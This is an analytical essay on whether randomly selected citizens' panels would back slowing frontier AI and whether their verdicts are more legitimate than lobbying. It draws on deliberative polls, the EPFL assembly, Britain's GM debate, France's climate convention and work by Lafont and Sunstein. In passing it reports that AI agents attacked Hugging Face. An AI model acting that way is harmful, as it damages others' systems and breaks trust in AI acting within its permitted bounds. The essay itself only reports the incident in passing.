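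6. The participants and the control group took the survey again.

Organisers use a control group because opinion can change over a few weeks without deliberation. If support for a policy rose from 50% to 55% among participants and from 50% to 52% in the control group, the organisers would credit deliberation with 3 of the 5 points, since the other 2 would probably have come anyway.

This comparison works best if the two groups are alike. In the chatbot poll, 1,545 people, or 39% of those invited, took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to persuasion than people who only complete a survey.

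After deliberating, participants in all four countries viewed AI more favorably. The share who said it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 78% to 82% in Brazil. These figures don't subtract any change in the control group. The shift may be partly because some participants tried a chatbot. The share of Americans in the poll who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71%.

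In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. People seem to have learned about particular faults while growing more comfortable with the technology overall.

Other deliberative polls have had similar effects. In one that Sveinung Arnesen ran with several colleagues, participants considered whether governments should use AI to resettle refugees, place people in work programmes and decide on parole, and became more supportive as they learned about these uses. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban treat growing optimism as an established result of such polls but say it is still unclear how much the effect varies between groups.

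That is a reason not to assume that deliberation will lead to a slowdown, but it doesn't refute premise 4. A person can find chatbots useful and still want their makers to build the next generation more slowly. Most people already say that AI is moving too fast, and the premise only requires that they still say so after hearing the other side.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, whereas participants in a deliberative poll answer the organisers' questions. An assembly can therefore show whether people who have studied AI would suggest slowing it unprompted. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL, a federal university of technology in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva.

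Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire on AI, and 177 of those said they could attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the local population in characteristics such as age, sex and education.

On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI and talked to two national politicians. On the second, they questioned experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. Two weeks later they narrowed these to five and set objectives for each. They spent the last day writing proposals, discussing them together and voting on which to keep.

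The assembly adopted 20 proposals. The English text of the final report contains 19 of them, and none includes a slowdown, a pause or a moratorium. Members wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, help for people who lose their jobs, a levy on companies whose AI permanently destroys jobs, labels for human-made work and a task force against cybercrime. They also wanted lasting public funding for AI research and development, which would speed up some of that work.

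The members' opening statement describes AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They wanted politicians to act without delay but did not call for AI to be slowed. The closest they came to restraining the technology itself was calling for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

This result counts somewhat against premise 4, because the members were free to ask for a slowdown and didn't. It would be stronger evidence if it came from a country with a leading AI company. Switzerland can't slow frontier AI alone, so members may have preferred proposals that Swiss authorities could carry out.

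They also heard little that would have led them to support a pause. The final report mentions no speaker who argued for one. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center, gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. The centre produces AI research, and the proposal for research funding names EPFL as a possible recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may have been right, but a critic of AI research would probably have chosen a different opening speaker.

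Before the assembly, 63% of questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 39 members who answered an exit survey had, on average, become more favourable towards AI. There was no control group, but opinion moved in the same direction in the deliberative polls.

### Has anyone asked a panel about a pause?

Most organisers have asked people how companies should build or use AI, which takes for granted that they will build it.

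| Panel | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave |
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI | 40 US residents | AI that uses health records, faces and other personal data |
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 people across the US and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms |
| EPFL, November 2025 | 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general |
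| Stanford and six companies, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | What AI agents should be allowed to do |
| Stanford and Meta, wearables | 550 people in the US and India | Privacy and control of AI devices that people wear |

The US Public Assembly met by video for eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, reports that members saw both benefits and risks in AI, and that most wanted government agencies and courts to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. By the end, nearly all members felt able to explain what AI is, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask the public harder questions. Zhang doesn't mention a recommendation to slow AI.

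The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which participants discussed a Colorado law on predictive algorithms, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a home. The law doesn't deal with generative AI, and participants weren't judging the race to build superintelligence. Because the poll's title is broad, a campaigner could easily cite it as the considered opinion of Americans on AI as a whole.

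A month later, working with partners including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, the lab asked people about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were open to those uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. The findings were useful to the companies, which wanted to know how to make agents that people would trust. The lab's *AI Wearables* describes another project with Meta, on what people expect of AI-powered devices and what controls they want.

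A Belgian panel had a wider subject. Its report, hosted by the consultancy Missions Publiques, presents nine messages to guide Belgian and European policy and summarises them as a call for a "responsible, ambitious and beneficial approach" to AI. The word "ambitious" suggests that the panel did not want to slow AI down.

None of these panels is known to have voted on a pause in frontier AI, though a local or academic panel may have done so, since these often get little publicity. The UK citizens' assembly results that Pull the Plug sees as a mandate would support a slowdown only if the members considered a slower pace and heard about its drawbacks, rather than just asking for tighter rules.

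Two smaller exercises did raise the question, but neither used a random sample. In March 2026, 62 people took part in an online vote on Polis, a platform where users agree or disagree with one another's short statements. One statement was that AI should slow down until we know more about how it affects people. The *Polis Deliberation Mirror* reports that 62% of the 37 people who voted on it agreed and 24% disagreed. By comparison, schools teaching children to question AI had 94% support. The slowdown statement ranked only sixteenth of 20 by how well it united the groups of voters. Participants had no briefing, so the vote is closer to a very small opinion poll than to a minipublic.

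The other exercise, a five-week study group, shows where a real panel might fail to agree. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints the final discussion among eight members, who came from several countries and had read and watched material on AI. They agreed that AI posed a serious threat to humanity but split when the moderator, Metta Spencer, asked about pausing AGI development. Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar, doubted that the group's recommendations could work without a pause. Konstantin Samoilov, a Russian energy executive, thought a pause useless because "bad guys" would carry on in secret. Brian von Herzen, a scientist, didn't believe anyone could get Chinese companies to stop.

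The group's members had signed up themselves, so they weren't a representative sample. But they disagreed mainly about whether a pause would work, and hardly at all about whether AI was dangerous, which suggests that a panel could accept everything advocates say about the risk and still reject a pause.

### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003, before deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, the British government paid for a national debate on the question, called "GM Nation?". Members of the public helped to frame the questions at early workshops. The organisers then supported hundreds of open meetings and received about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. But anyone could take part, and people with strong opinions were the most likely to do so.

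The organisers had expected this, so they also recruited 77 members of the public into ten closed groups. Each group met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, members looked into GM for themselves and kept diaries. They began less hostile and less certain than the people at open meetings. By the end they were more willing to accept that GM might help medicine or poorer countries, but also more worried about the risks, especially unknown long-term effects on health and the environment. The debate's steering board concluded that the more people engaged with GM, the harder their attitudes became.

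This is the best precedent for premise 4, because people began with vague unease, studied the subject and became more cautious. But there was no control group, and 77 people are too few to represent a country. Academic evaluators separately surveyed the wider public and found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. They concluded that outright opposition was probably less common than the debate had made it seem.

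People may have grown warier of GM crops and fonder of AI partly because they were considering different questions. The closed groups discussed whether Britain should have GM crops, while the AI panels mostly discussed how to use something that was already on their phones. A chatbot is also useful to the person trying it, whereas GM crops offered British shoppers very little. And Britain had recently been through an epidemic of mad cow disease, during which ministers wrongly assured the public that beef was safe.

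Frontier AI resembles both cases. A panel would hear about products its members already use and dangers nobody can yet measure. Like the closed groups, its members might come away with a higher opinion of the benefits and a greater fear of the risks.

Timing mattered as well. The debate ended before the government published the results of its field trials on how GM crops affected farmland wildlife. The EPFL assembly met eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and ten months before the heads of the largest companies called for a slower pace. A panel that met now would consider different facts, and its verdict could be out of date by the following summer.

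In March 2004 the government refused to ban GM crops and approved one variety of maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the variety, abandoned it within weeks.

### A hypothetical panel of 100

In June 2025 Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt, who disagree about AI, discussed what a panel would decide about its pace in the comments on Barnett's Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, believes the benefits of faster progress outweigh the risks for people alive today. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked him to imagine 100 randomly selected English speakers who spent several months reading and talking to experts. The panel would then decide how much risk of violent disempowerment to accept in return for faster AI, and whether speeding up AI globally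 was good.

Barnett predicted that people who studied the question would want development to "continue roughly at its current rate, though probably slightly slower", with more regulation of familiar problems such as job losses and harm to children. Barnett also expected a sizeable minority to insist on staying ahead of China. Barnett reasoned that most policymakers, academics and other experts who had examined the question took this view, and that ordinary people would largely defer to them.

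"Slightly slower" is technically a slowdown, so an opponent of slowing AI was predicting that the panel would narrowly confirm premise 4 but not support anything like a pause.

The prediction also depends on what experts think, and that has changed. In June 2025 no head of a leading company was publicly asking for a slower pace, but by September 2026 several were. If panel members defer to experts, the same reasoning now points to a larger slowdown than it did then. But AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

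People also might not defer to experts. In EPFL's questionnaire, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, but only 10% had high trust in technology companies. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, one in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Britain's closed groups grew more worried about GM even though leading scientists generally thought approved GM food was safe to eat.

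Barnett objected, more basically, that the exercise wouldn't measure people's preferences. Barnett argued that people think differently about large, impersonal policy questions than about their own lives, and that a few months isn't long enough to master a subject like this. In Barnett's view, we rightly leave vaccine policy to people with PhDs rather than to people who have read about vaccines online for a few months. A verdict in favour of a pause would probably not have changed Barnett's mind, though that would have depended on how the organisers ran the panel.

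The comparison with vaccines is fair where the question is technical. A panel shouldn't try to work out whether a certain training method makes AI deceptive. But a PhD doesn't qualify someone to decide how much danger other people should accept in exchange for faster growth. And if several months of study aren't enough to qualify a panel, almost no one in Congress is qualified either, since hardly any members have spent that long on AI.

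### Experts, briefings and questions

Organisers could influence a panel's verdict by choosing who speaks to it. If one panel heard from Soares and another from an economist who expects AI to double living standards, the panels would probably reach different conclusions, even if both speakers were honest and well informed. The usual remedy is to invite both, but then someone has to decide how to divide the time. Equal time exaggerates the support for whichever view is rarer among experts, while time in proportion to that support brings the panel closer to the deference that Barnett expected.

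The briefing matters most on questions that members need answered but experts can only guess at, such as what would happen if the United States paused. A briefer could tell members that China would probably take the lead, or that both governments fear the same outcome and might agree to stop together. Spencer's study group shows how much this choice can matter. Before its members answered the question about a pause, Spencer remarked that many of the people most alarmed about AI had given up hope of stopping it. Most of the discussion that followed was about whether anyone could enforce a pause.

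The wording of the question can partly determine the answer. If organisers ask how to make frontier AI safe, members will propose safeguards, as they did on agents. If they ask whether companies should build superintelligence before anyone can control it, most members will say no. It would be fairer for organisers to explain the likely drawbacks of several policies and ask members to rank the policies. The options could include continuing under present rules, continuing with mandatory safety tests, slowing down by international agreement, and pausing for two years.

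A campaign group or AI company that pays for a panel will be tempted to choose favourable experts. Organisers can reduce suspicion of bias by letting each side choose half of the speakers and check the other side's material. They could also test the briefing's influence by splitting 400 people at random into two panels of 200 and giving each a different briefing. A gap of more than about 10 percentage points between the panels' verdicts would be unlikely to arise by chance. A small gap would be good evidence that the participants' conclusion didn't depend on who wrote the briefing.

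### How much 40 people can show

Even a perfectly balanced panel is a small sample. Suppose that 24 of 40 members, or 60%, vote for a slowdown. If chance alone decided who was on the panel, the margin of error at the usual 95% level would be

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.15

A panel of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. A 60% majority on the panel is therefore consistent with support from anywhere between about 45% of the population, which is a minority, and 75%, if everyone had gone through the same process. About 27 of the 40 would have to agree before we could be reasonably confident that most people would.

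Larger panels narrow the range. With 60% support, it is about 50% to 70% for Greenblatt's 100 people and 53% to 67% for a panel of 200. Deliberative polls usually have a few hundred participants partly for this reason. Citizens' assemblies are smaller because 400 people can't easily write a text together.

The formula also understates the margin of error for assemblies, because it treats members' votes as independent. Members spend days talking to one another, and one of them can persuade a whole table. Suppose that 40 people work in five groups of eight, and that votes within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then multiplied by 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of that, rising from 15 to about 20 points, so 60% on the panel could mean anything from 40% to 80% outside it.

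A weighted lottery can correct only for traits the organisers know about. EPFL's lottery matched participants to the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but not on how they felt about AI. Only about one in 40 of the people who received a letter volunteered for all four days, and they may well have been more interested in AI than those who didn't, whether out of enthusiasm or fear.

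Members of a single assembly also have the same speakers, facilitators and briefing, and adding members doesn't correct for any influence these have. Ten assemblies of 40 people, each with its own speakers, would test premise 4 better than one assembly of 400, because the organisers could see how often the verdict changed with the speakers.

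## Would a citizens' verdict carry more legitimacy than lobbying?

A government that slows AI as a precaution restricts people before anyone has shown that their work does harm. It has to judge that the risk is too large to accept, and expertise alone can't settle that. Suppose every expert agreed that a slowdown would cut the chance of human extinction from 3% to 2%, but would delay medicines that could have saved 50 million people. On average, the slowdown would save 80 million lives (1% of 8 billion) and lose 50 million. But the 50 million deaths would be nearly certain, while extinction probably wouldn't happen either way. Experts who agreed on every number could still disagree about what to do, and so could a cancer patient and the parent of a newborn.

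Premise 5 of the argument is that when the public makes this judgement by deliberating, its verdict has a legitimacy that lobbying lacks. Political theorists debate whether the verdict would deserve more authority, and survey researchers have tested whether people would think it did.

### Sunstein on fear and precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that public judgements about risk can go badly wrong. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) criticises the strong form of precaution, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, just as people sensibly buy smoke alarms, but he objects that there are risks on every side. Slowing AI might delay a cure or let a hostile government take the lead, so a rule against creating risks would forbid slowing down as well as pressing ahead.

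Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, such as an attack by AI agents after a week of headlines. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. They mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit, trust nature more than technology, and overlook the side effects of regulation. In *Laws of Fear*, his later book, Sunstein adds that politicians and interest groups exploit these habits.

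The same habits could make people fear AI too little. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so one may come to mind less easily than a plane crash.

Sunstein's remedy is deliberative democracy, in which officials answer to the public but must also check the facts and give reasons. He wants governments to respond to people's values without acting on their factual mistakes. However, much of the deliberation he has in mind takes place among experts who weigh costs against benefits. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) objects that this takes decisions about risk away from the public, and that what looks like irrational fear often expresses people's cultural values. *Risk regulation* (2006), a blog post on the dispute, finds their criticism of Sunstein better than their rather vague ideas for new institutions.

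A minipublic is a more definite proposal. It lets ordinary people apply their own values after hearing about the risks on both sides. But discussion alone isn't enough, since Sunstein's other work shows that like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk to one another. The members need to disagree at the start, and somebody has to tell them the downsides of a slowdown.

### What a panel has that lobbyists lack

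Several features might make a panel's verdict legitimate. Organisers choose the members by lot, so no company or campaign group can pick them. *Minipublics beyond representation* (2019) notes that Venice and Florence used lotteries to stop any one family or faction from dominating the government. The members hear balanced evidence and publish their reasons, which lets outsiders check how they reached their conclusions. They also don't have to seek re-election and usually don't represent a client.

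Members have a stake in AI as workers, patients and parents, but a good lottery includes people with these interests in roughly the same proportions as the population. Serving on a panel can also give members new political ambitions. At least six members of the French climate convention, described below, later joined political parties and ran for office.

Lobbying is a lawful way to represent interests, and in the United States the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. Lobbyists can tell legislators how a rule would affect an industry, something 40 people chosen by lot may not know. Groups that want to slow AI development also lobby.

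Access to officials is unequal. A large company can pay people to meet officials every week, while a translator who is losing work to AI can write a letter. AI companies also have much of the technical knowledge that regulators need. DemNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that this lets companies shape the rules for their own products.

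Companies can also commission public deliberation. The Odyssean Institute, which wants citizens to have real authority over AI, compares OpenAI's programme of public input to market research. Like the "democratic inputs" that Lazar and Pascal criticise, such exercises leave the company in control, so they share some of lobbying's faults.

Lobbyists don't claim to speak for the whole public, and an official who listens to them still makes the decision and answers for it. It is therefore fairer to compare lobbying and a citizens' verdict as two kinds of advice to an elected government. A citizens' panel gives better advice on what risks the public would accept, while a lobbyist may give better advice on how a rule would work in practice.

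### When is it reasonable to trust a panel?

Few people have time to study AI policy, so most have to trust somebody else's judgement. In 2012, the political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren explained when people might place that trust in a minipublic, or citizens' panel. They describe trust as letting others judge on your behalf without watching them closely, which is reasonable if those people share your interests and know enough to judge well. Politicians and lobbyists often don't share the public's interests because they have elections to win or clients to serve. Panel members are more likely to share them, and they have had time to learn about the issue.

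MacKenzie and Warren describe two uses for this trust. Voters in a referendum can take a panel's conclusion as a cue, much as they might follow a well-informed friend. Officials can also consult a panel on a new issue, before most people have formed an opinion, to learn what the public would probably think. Frontier AI partly fits this second case, since most people have a view on its pace but few have one on a particular policy.

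Warren and John Gastil make a related case in *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?* They argue that modern democracies already depend on trust but do little to help citizens decide whom to trust.

None of this justifies trusting every panel. In *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?*, Ballangé (2024) argues that supporters have underestimated what it takes to earn public trust and risk a backlash. Before relying on a panel about AI, a careful person would check who chose the speakers and how large the majority was. MacKenzie and Warren's argument is also weaker where people's interests conflict, because an AI engineer and an illustrator can't both assume that the panel's majority shares their interests.

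### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against giving minipublics power in general. People who weren't drawn in the lottery didn't choose the members, can't remove them and took no part in their discussions. In her view, requiring those people to obey the panel's decision bypasses them.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, starts from the idea that citizens owe one another reasons for the laws they impose. The people bound by a decision should be able to endorse it as their own, however good it is. Supporters of minipublics, which are citizen panels chosen by lottery, say that deliberation filters out ill-informed opinions and that the lottery makes the panel mirror the population. Lafont argues that neither claim justifies giving the panel power, and that deliberation changes the panelists' opinions so that they no longer reflect the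 population's.

If a panel should decide because its judgement is better than the public's, it is hard to see why its members should be chosen at random. A group of experts might judge even better, as might a panel that excluded people with likely biases, the way lawyers do when they select a jury. The same reasoning would also count against elections, because voters don't have to deliberate before they vote.

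One argument for letting the panel decide is that its members are like the rest of us. Lafont accepts that they are probably ordinary people without hidden agendas, but they won't all share our values. If the public disagrees about AI, an accurate sample will too. Say that 60 of 100 members vote for a slowdown. The other 40 heard the same evidence, so someone outside the panel can't assume that she would have sided with the 60. If she reads the panel's report and decides that she agrees with it, she is trusting her own judgement rather than the panel's.

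Deliberation also makes the members less like the rest of the public. They begin with roughly the same opinions, then learn things and change their minds, which is the purpose of deliberating. Lafont calls it "a clear case of usurpation" to present their new opinions as the voice of the people. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, concedes that the process leaves the rest of the population "largely untouched".

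She also has a practical worry that a politician can easily reopen a question if a panel settles it while most people remain unpersuaded. She argues that Europeans' broad agreement in rejecting the death penalty protects that policy better than any panel could. A slowdown that rested on a 100-person panel's verdict might not survive the next election.

Lafont still sees good uses for minipublics. A minority can cite a panel's verdict to make the majority reconsider, and when a panel and the public agree with each other but not with the government, campaigners can use the verdict to pressure officials. The second use could come to apply to AI, since most Americans say AI is moving too fast and the Trump administration wants to press ahead. If a balanced panel also chose a slowdown, advocates could say the government was ignoring both popular and considered opinion. If the panel rejected a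 slowdown, opponents of one could use the verdict to challenge the polls.

### Replies to Lafont

Defenders of minipublics point out that people already obey judges and central bankers whom they can't vote out. Lafont can answer that elected parliaments give those officials their powers and can take them away. But a parliament could also create a binding panel by law and abolish it later. This defence works well for a panel with one limited task, but much less well for a permanent assembly with the last word on AI.

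Defenders also deny that people who follow a panel do so blindly, since journalists and opponents can examine its published reasons. Lafont, in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, accepts that blind deference takes more than one form, and distinguishes the political form from relying on other people's information. Someone who can inspect a panel's reasons is better informed but still has no control over a binding decision.

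The objection only slightly weakens premise 5. Most of us didn't choose the AI companies' lobbyists and can't remove them, and Lafont agrees that panels represent the population better than other political institutions do. Her argument is about who should decide, whereas premise 5 compares two influences on the decision. Her objection is, however, a serious problem for Pull the Plug's demand for binding assemblies.

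### Advisory panels, binding panels and referendums

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Elected politicians | Voters can remove whoever decides | Politicians can adopt only the proposals they like |
| Binding panel | The panel | Politicians can't ignore the result | Everyone else has no say |
| Panel, then referendum | All voters | Non-participants have the last word | Voters may know little about the panel's reasons |

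Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who wants a global assembly on AI, thinks purely advisory panels are too weak. In the DemNext interview *Politics Without Politicians*, she says they are open to capture and to "participation washing", which gives people an illusion of power without any control. But when Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger ran the same experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland for *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, they found that people moderately liked minipublics and were very reluctant to give them power. People also wanted safeguards, such as larger panels or large majorities for recommendations.

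A referendum answers Lafont's main objection because everyone can vote. Ireland legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018 this way, after panels had recommended both. But voters don't always approve a panel's proposal. In 2005, about 58% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system proposed by an assembly of 160 people, just short of the 60% it needed.

Lafont doubts that a referendum preserves the benefits of deliberation, because voters who never hear the panel's reasons will vote on their original opinions. Már and Gastil's (2021) American experiments partly ease this concern. A minipublic's findings influenced voters and taught them more than an ordinary voter pamphlet did, and these effects were largely the same whether or not voters trusted the panel.

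### Do people accept a panel's decision?

People who get the policy they want tend to call the process fair however the decision was made, so researchers learn most from those who don't get it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, surveyed 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020–21 and asked whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read about an imaginary decision that went against their view.

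The researchers randomly varied whether parliament or a referendum made the decision, whether there had been a citizens' assembly and, if so, whether the decision followed its recommendation. Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result from 0 to 10. The table gives the average ratings implied by the published estimates, with fairness first and acceptance second.

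| Final decision by | No assembly | Assembly followed | Assembly overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 4.7 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 6.3 | 5.0 / 5.6 |
| Referendum | 6.3 / 6.8 | 6.9 / 7.1 | 6.9 / 7.0 |

Averaged over both kinds of decision, an assembly whose advice was followed raised fairness by 0.96 points (37% of a standard deviation) and acceptance by 0.58 points (22%). An assembly that decision-makers overruled raised fairness by only 0.45 points and had no clear effect on acceptance. A referendum had larger effects than either, adding about 1.5 points to fairness and 1.2 to acceptance. The assembly's benefits were mainly among people with little trust in politicians.

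If AI were similar, a government that slowed development on an assembly's advice could expect its opponents to accept the decision a little more readily, by about half a point out of ten. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because Ireland has held several well-known assemblies and most Americans have never seen one at work.

Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, tested premise 5 more directly. He gave 2,376 people examples of decisions on 42 issues and compared citizens' assemblies with experts, written consultations, public meetings, polls and interest groups as sources of advice. Assemblies made a decision seem more legitimate than no outside advice did, but experts and consultations helped more. Advice from interest groups, the closest thing to lobbying in the experiment, did not reduce perceived legitimacy; only polling did. But people might judge private meetings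 with lobbyists more harshly than open requests for advice from interest groups.

Graham also found that advice raised perceived legitimacy most among people who disliked the decision, but didn't make them more willing to accept it. This conflicts with the Irish result, but both are consistent with earlier experiments by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, who found that people's acceptance depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the authorities had reached it. Many people who support a slowdown would probably praise a panel that recommended one and find fault with a panel that didn't, and their opponents would probably do the reverse.

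The features that theorists value don't seem to impress the public much. In Graham's experiment, it made no noticeable difference whether the description emphasised an assembly's deliberation, its resemblance to the population or both. Már and Gastil found that Americans were on average unsure about minipublics or inclined to distrust them, and that details of the design didn't increase their trust. One of their results suggests that hearing about balanced testimony from both sides reduced it. But in another experiment, with 1,308 participants, Germann found that even small biases in a panel's make-up affected how legitimate people thought it was.

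### France's unfiltered promise

France has come close to giving a citizens' assembly real power. In April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests set off partly by a planned rise in the carbon tax, President Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate. According to the French think tank Terra Nova (2020), he promised to send its most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation, though he couldn't guarantee that parliament would pass them.

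About 150 people chosen by lot met over nine months, at a cost of €6.7 million. They were asked to propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, observed the meetings and concluded that the organisers influenced the discussion but didn't control it. The members dropped a carbon tax from the agenda, for example. They finished in June 2020 with 149 proposals, some put into legal language with lawyers' help.

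A week later Macron accepted 146 of the proposals and rejected three: a change to the preamble of the constitution, a 4% tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. The government then rewrote many of those he had accepted, and parliament considered more than 7,000 amendments before passing a climate law in July 2021. In its own study, the government estimated that its bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target.

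When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them gave zero on many questions, apparently in protest. The members still gave citizens' assemblies 7.6 for their ability to improve democracy.

Researchers disagree about how badly the proposals fared. In a 2021 count cited by Germann and colleagues, the political scientist Dimitri Courant found that the government had rejected 53%, weakened or changed another 37%, and left only 10% intact. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that 20% had been implemented and another 51% implemented in modified form. The government had more time to act before the later count, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a modified proposal is a success. The 2025 paper also found that the government preferred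 incentives to regulation. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a panel will get frontier AI slowed, because a slowdown would almost certainly require regulation.

The members voted against asking for a referendum on their main proposals. Some feared that people would use it to vote for or against Macron. Others said that the public wasn't as "enlightened" as they had become, which is almost exactly what Lafont worries about. Yet more than 65% of the public supported each measure the researchers asked about. People liked the proposals much better than the convention itself. Among those who had heard of the convention by autumn 2020, 74% doubted that its members were representative, and only 28% of all respondents were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues.

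A similar promise about AI would face the same legal limits. A British prime minister could pledge to carry out whatever an assembly decided, but Parliament could still vote the decision down.

### Are ordinary people competent to judge?

In February 2026 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, said that binding assemblies would probably be a disaster because much of the public had been so wrong about vaccines, GM crops and nuclear power. The sociologist Salvador Juan raised a similar doubt about the French convention in *The Climate Convention* (2019), asking how 150 citizens could reach sound conclusions in a few weekends when researchers spend years on the same problems.

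Another commenter on LessWrong replied that assembly members differ from the wider public because organisers pay them to study the issue and hear from experts. That is true, but study doesn't always bring people closer to the experts' view, as the closed groups in Britain's GM debate showed.

In 2017 the South Korean government, which wanted to move away from nuclear energy, halted work on two half-built reactors for about three months and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish them. After studying the question, 59.5% said yes, and building resumed, though the panel also favoured reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power in the long run. This is a rare example of a government pausing a technology while the public decided, although the pause covered only one building site.

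The three examples in the objection also differ. Someone who thinks vaccines cause autism is factually mistaken. Someone who opposes GM crops may be mistaken about food safety, or may just see little benefit in the crops and dislike the companies that own the seeds.

It would be difficult to show whether a citizens' panel had judged the risk of frontier AI well or badly, because experts agree much less about it than about vaccines. Large trials show how well a vaccine works, but nobody can run a trial of superintelligence, and specialists' estimates of the danger vary enormously.

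### Dividing the work

One response is to give citizens only the questions that don't require technical expertise. Under a 2026 proposal, assemblies would decide what society values and how much risk it will accept. Experts would work out what went wrong in a technical incident, because that work has to be fast and may involve information too dangerous to share widely. Officials would handle emergencies within limits that an assembly had set beforehand, and an assembly could later review whether they had acted legitimately.

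Under this plan, after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, engineers would find out how the agents got in. An assembly might already have decided that officials could order a company to shut down a model for up to 30 days, and that a longer shutdown would need a vote in parliament. DemNext similarly says that experts can tell us what is possible and the public has to say what is desirable.

France in effect did the reverse when its government chose the emissions target, which was largely a question of values, and asked citizens to devise the measures, which was partly a technical question. A few days before the final vote, the citizens received only rough estimates of how much each measure would cut emissions, and no estimate of the combined effect. They might have been better placed to decide how much inconvenience the country should accept for a given cut.

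It is hard to separate values from facts when the facts are uncertain. Suppose an assembly says that no company may train a model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. One evaluator puts the chance for a new model at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 20. Whoever chooses between the evaluators then largely decides whether the company may train the model.

The assembly could also decide what should happen when experts disagree. It might require a company to wait until every evaluator puts the risk below the limit, or let the company proceed if most do. That is a choice about how cautious to be, and ordinary people are as entitled to make it as anyone. To avoid the mistake Sunstein describes, they would also need to consider the risks of waiting. They wouldn't be voting for a slowdown as such, since development might continue at full speed if companies could stay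 within the limit.

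## Does the argument treat democracy as a means to a fixed end?

An assembly could decide that AI development should go faster, which would dismay many of the people who ask for assemblies. That dismay points to an inconsistency, because someone who wants AI slowed whatever the public decides cannot also use the public's decision to justify slowing it.

This objection can be tested by asking whether an advocate would accept a decision to continue at the present pace, or to accelerate, from a public that had heard both sides. An advocate who would accept it can claim that the public has authority over the question, while one who wouldn't is relying on something else, most likely the danger of AI, and mentions the public because it happens to agree.

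Accepting a verdict doesn't mean agreeing with it. *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* (2010) recounts a difficulty this raises, which the philosopher Richard Wollheim described in 1962. A voter believes that the government ought to adopt policy A, but also that it ought to adopt whatever the majority chooses. If the majority chooses B, she seems to believe that the government ought to adopt two incompatible policies.

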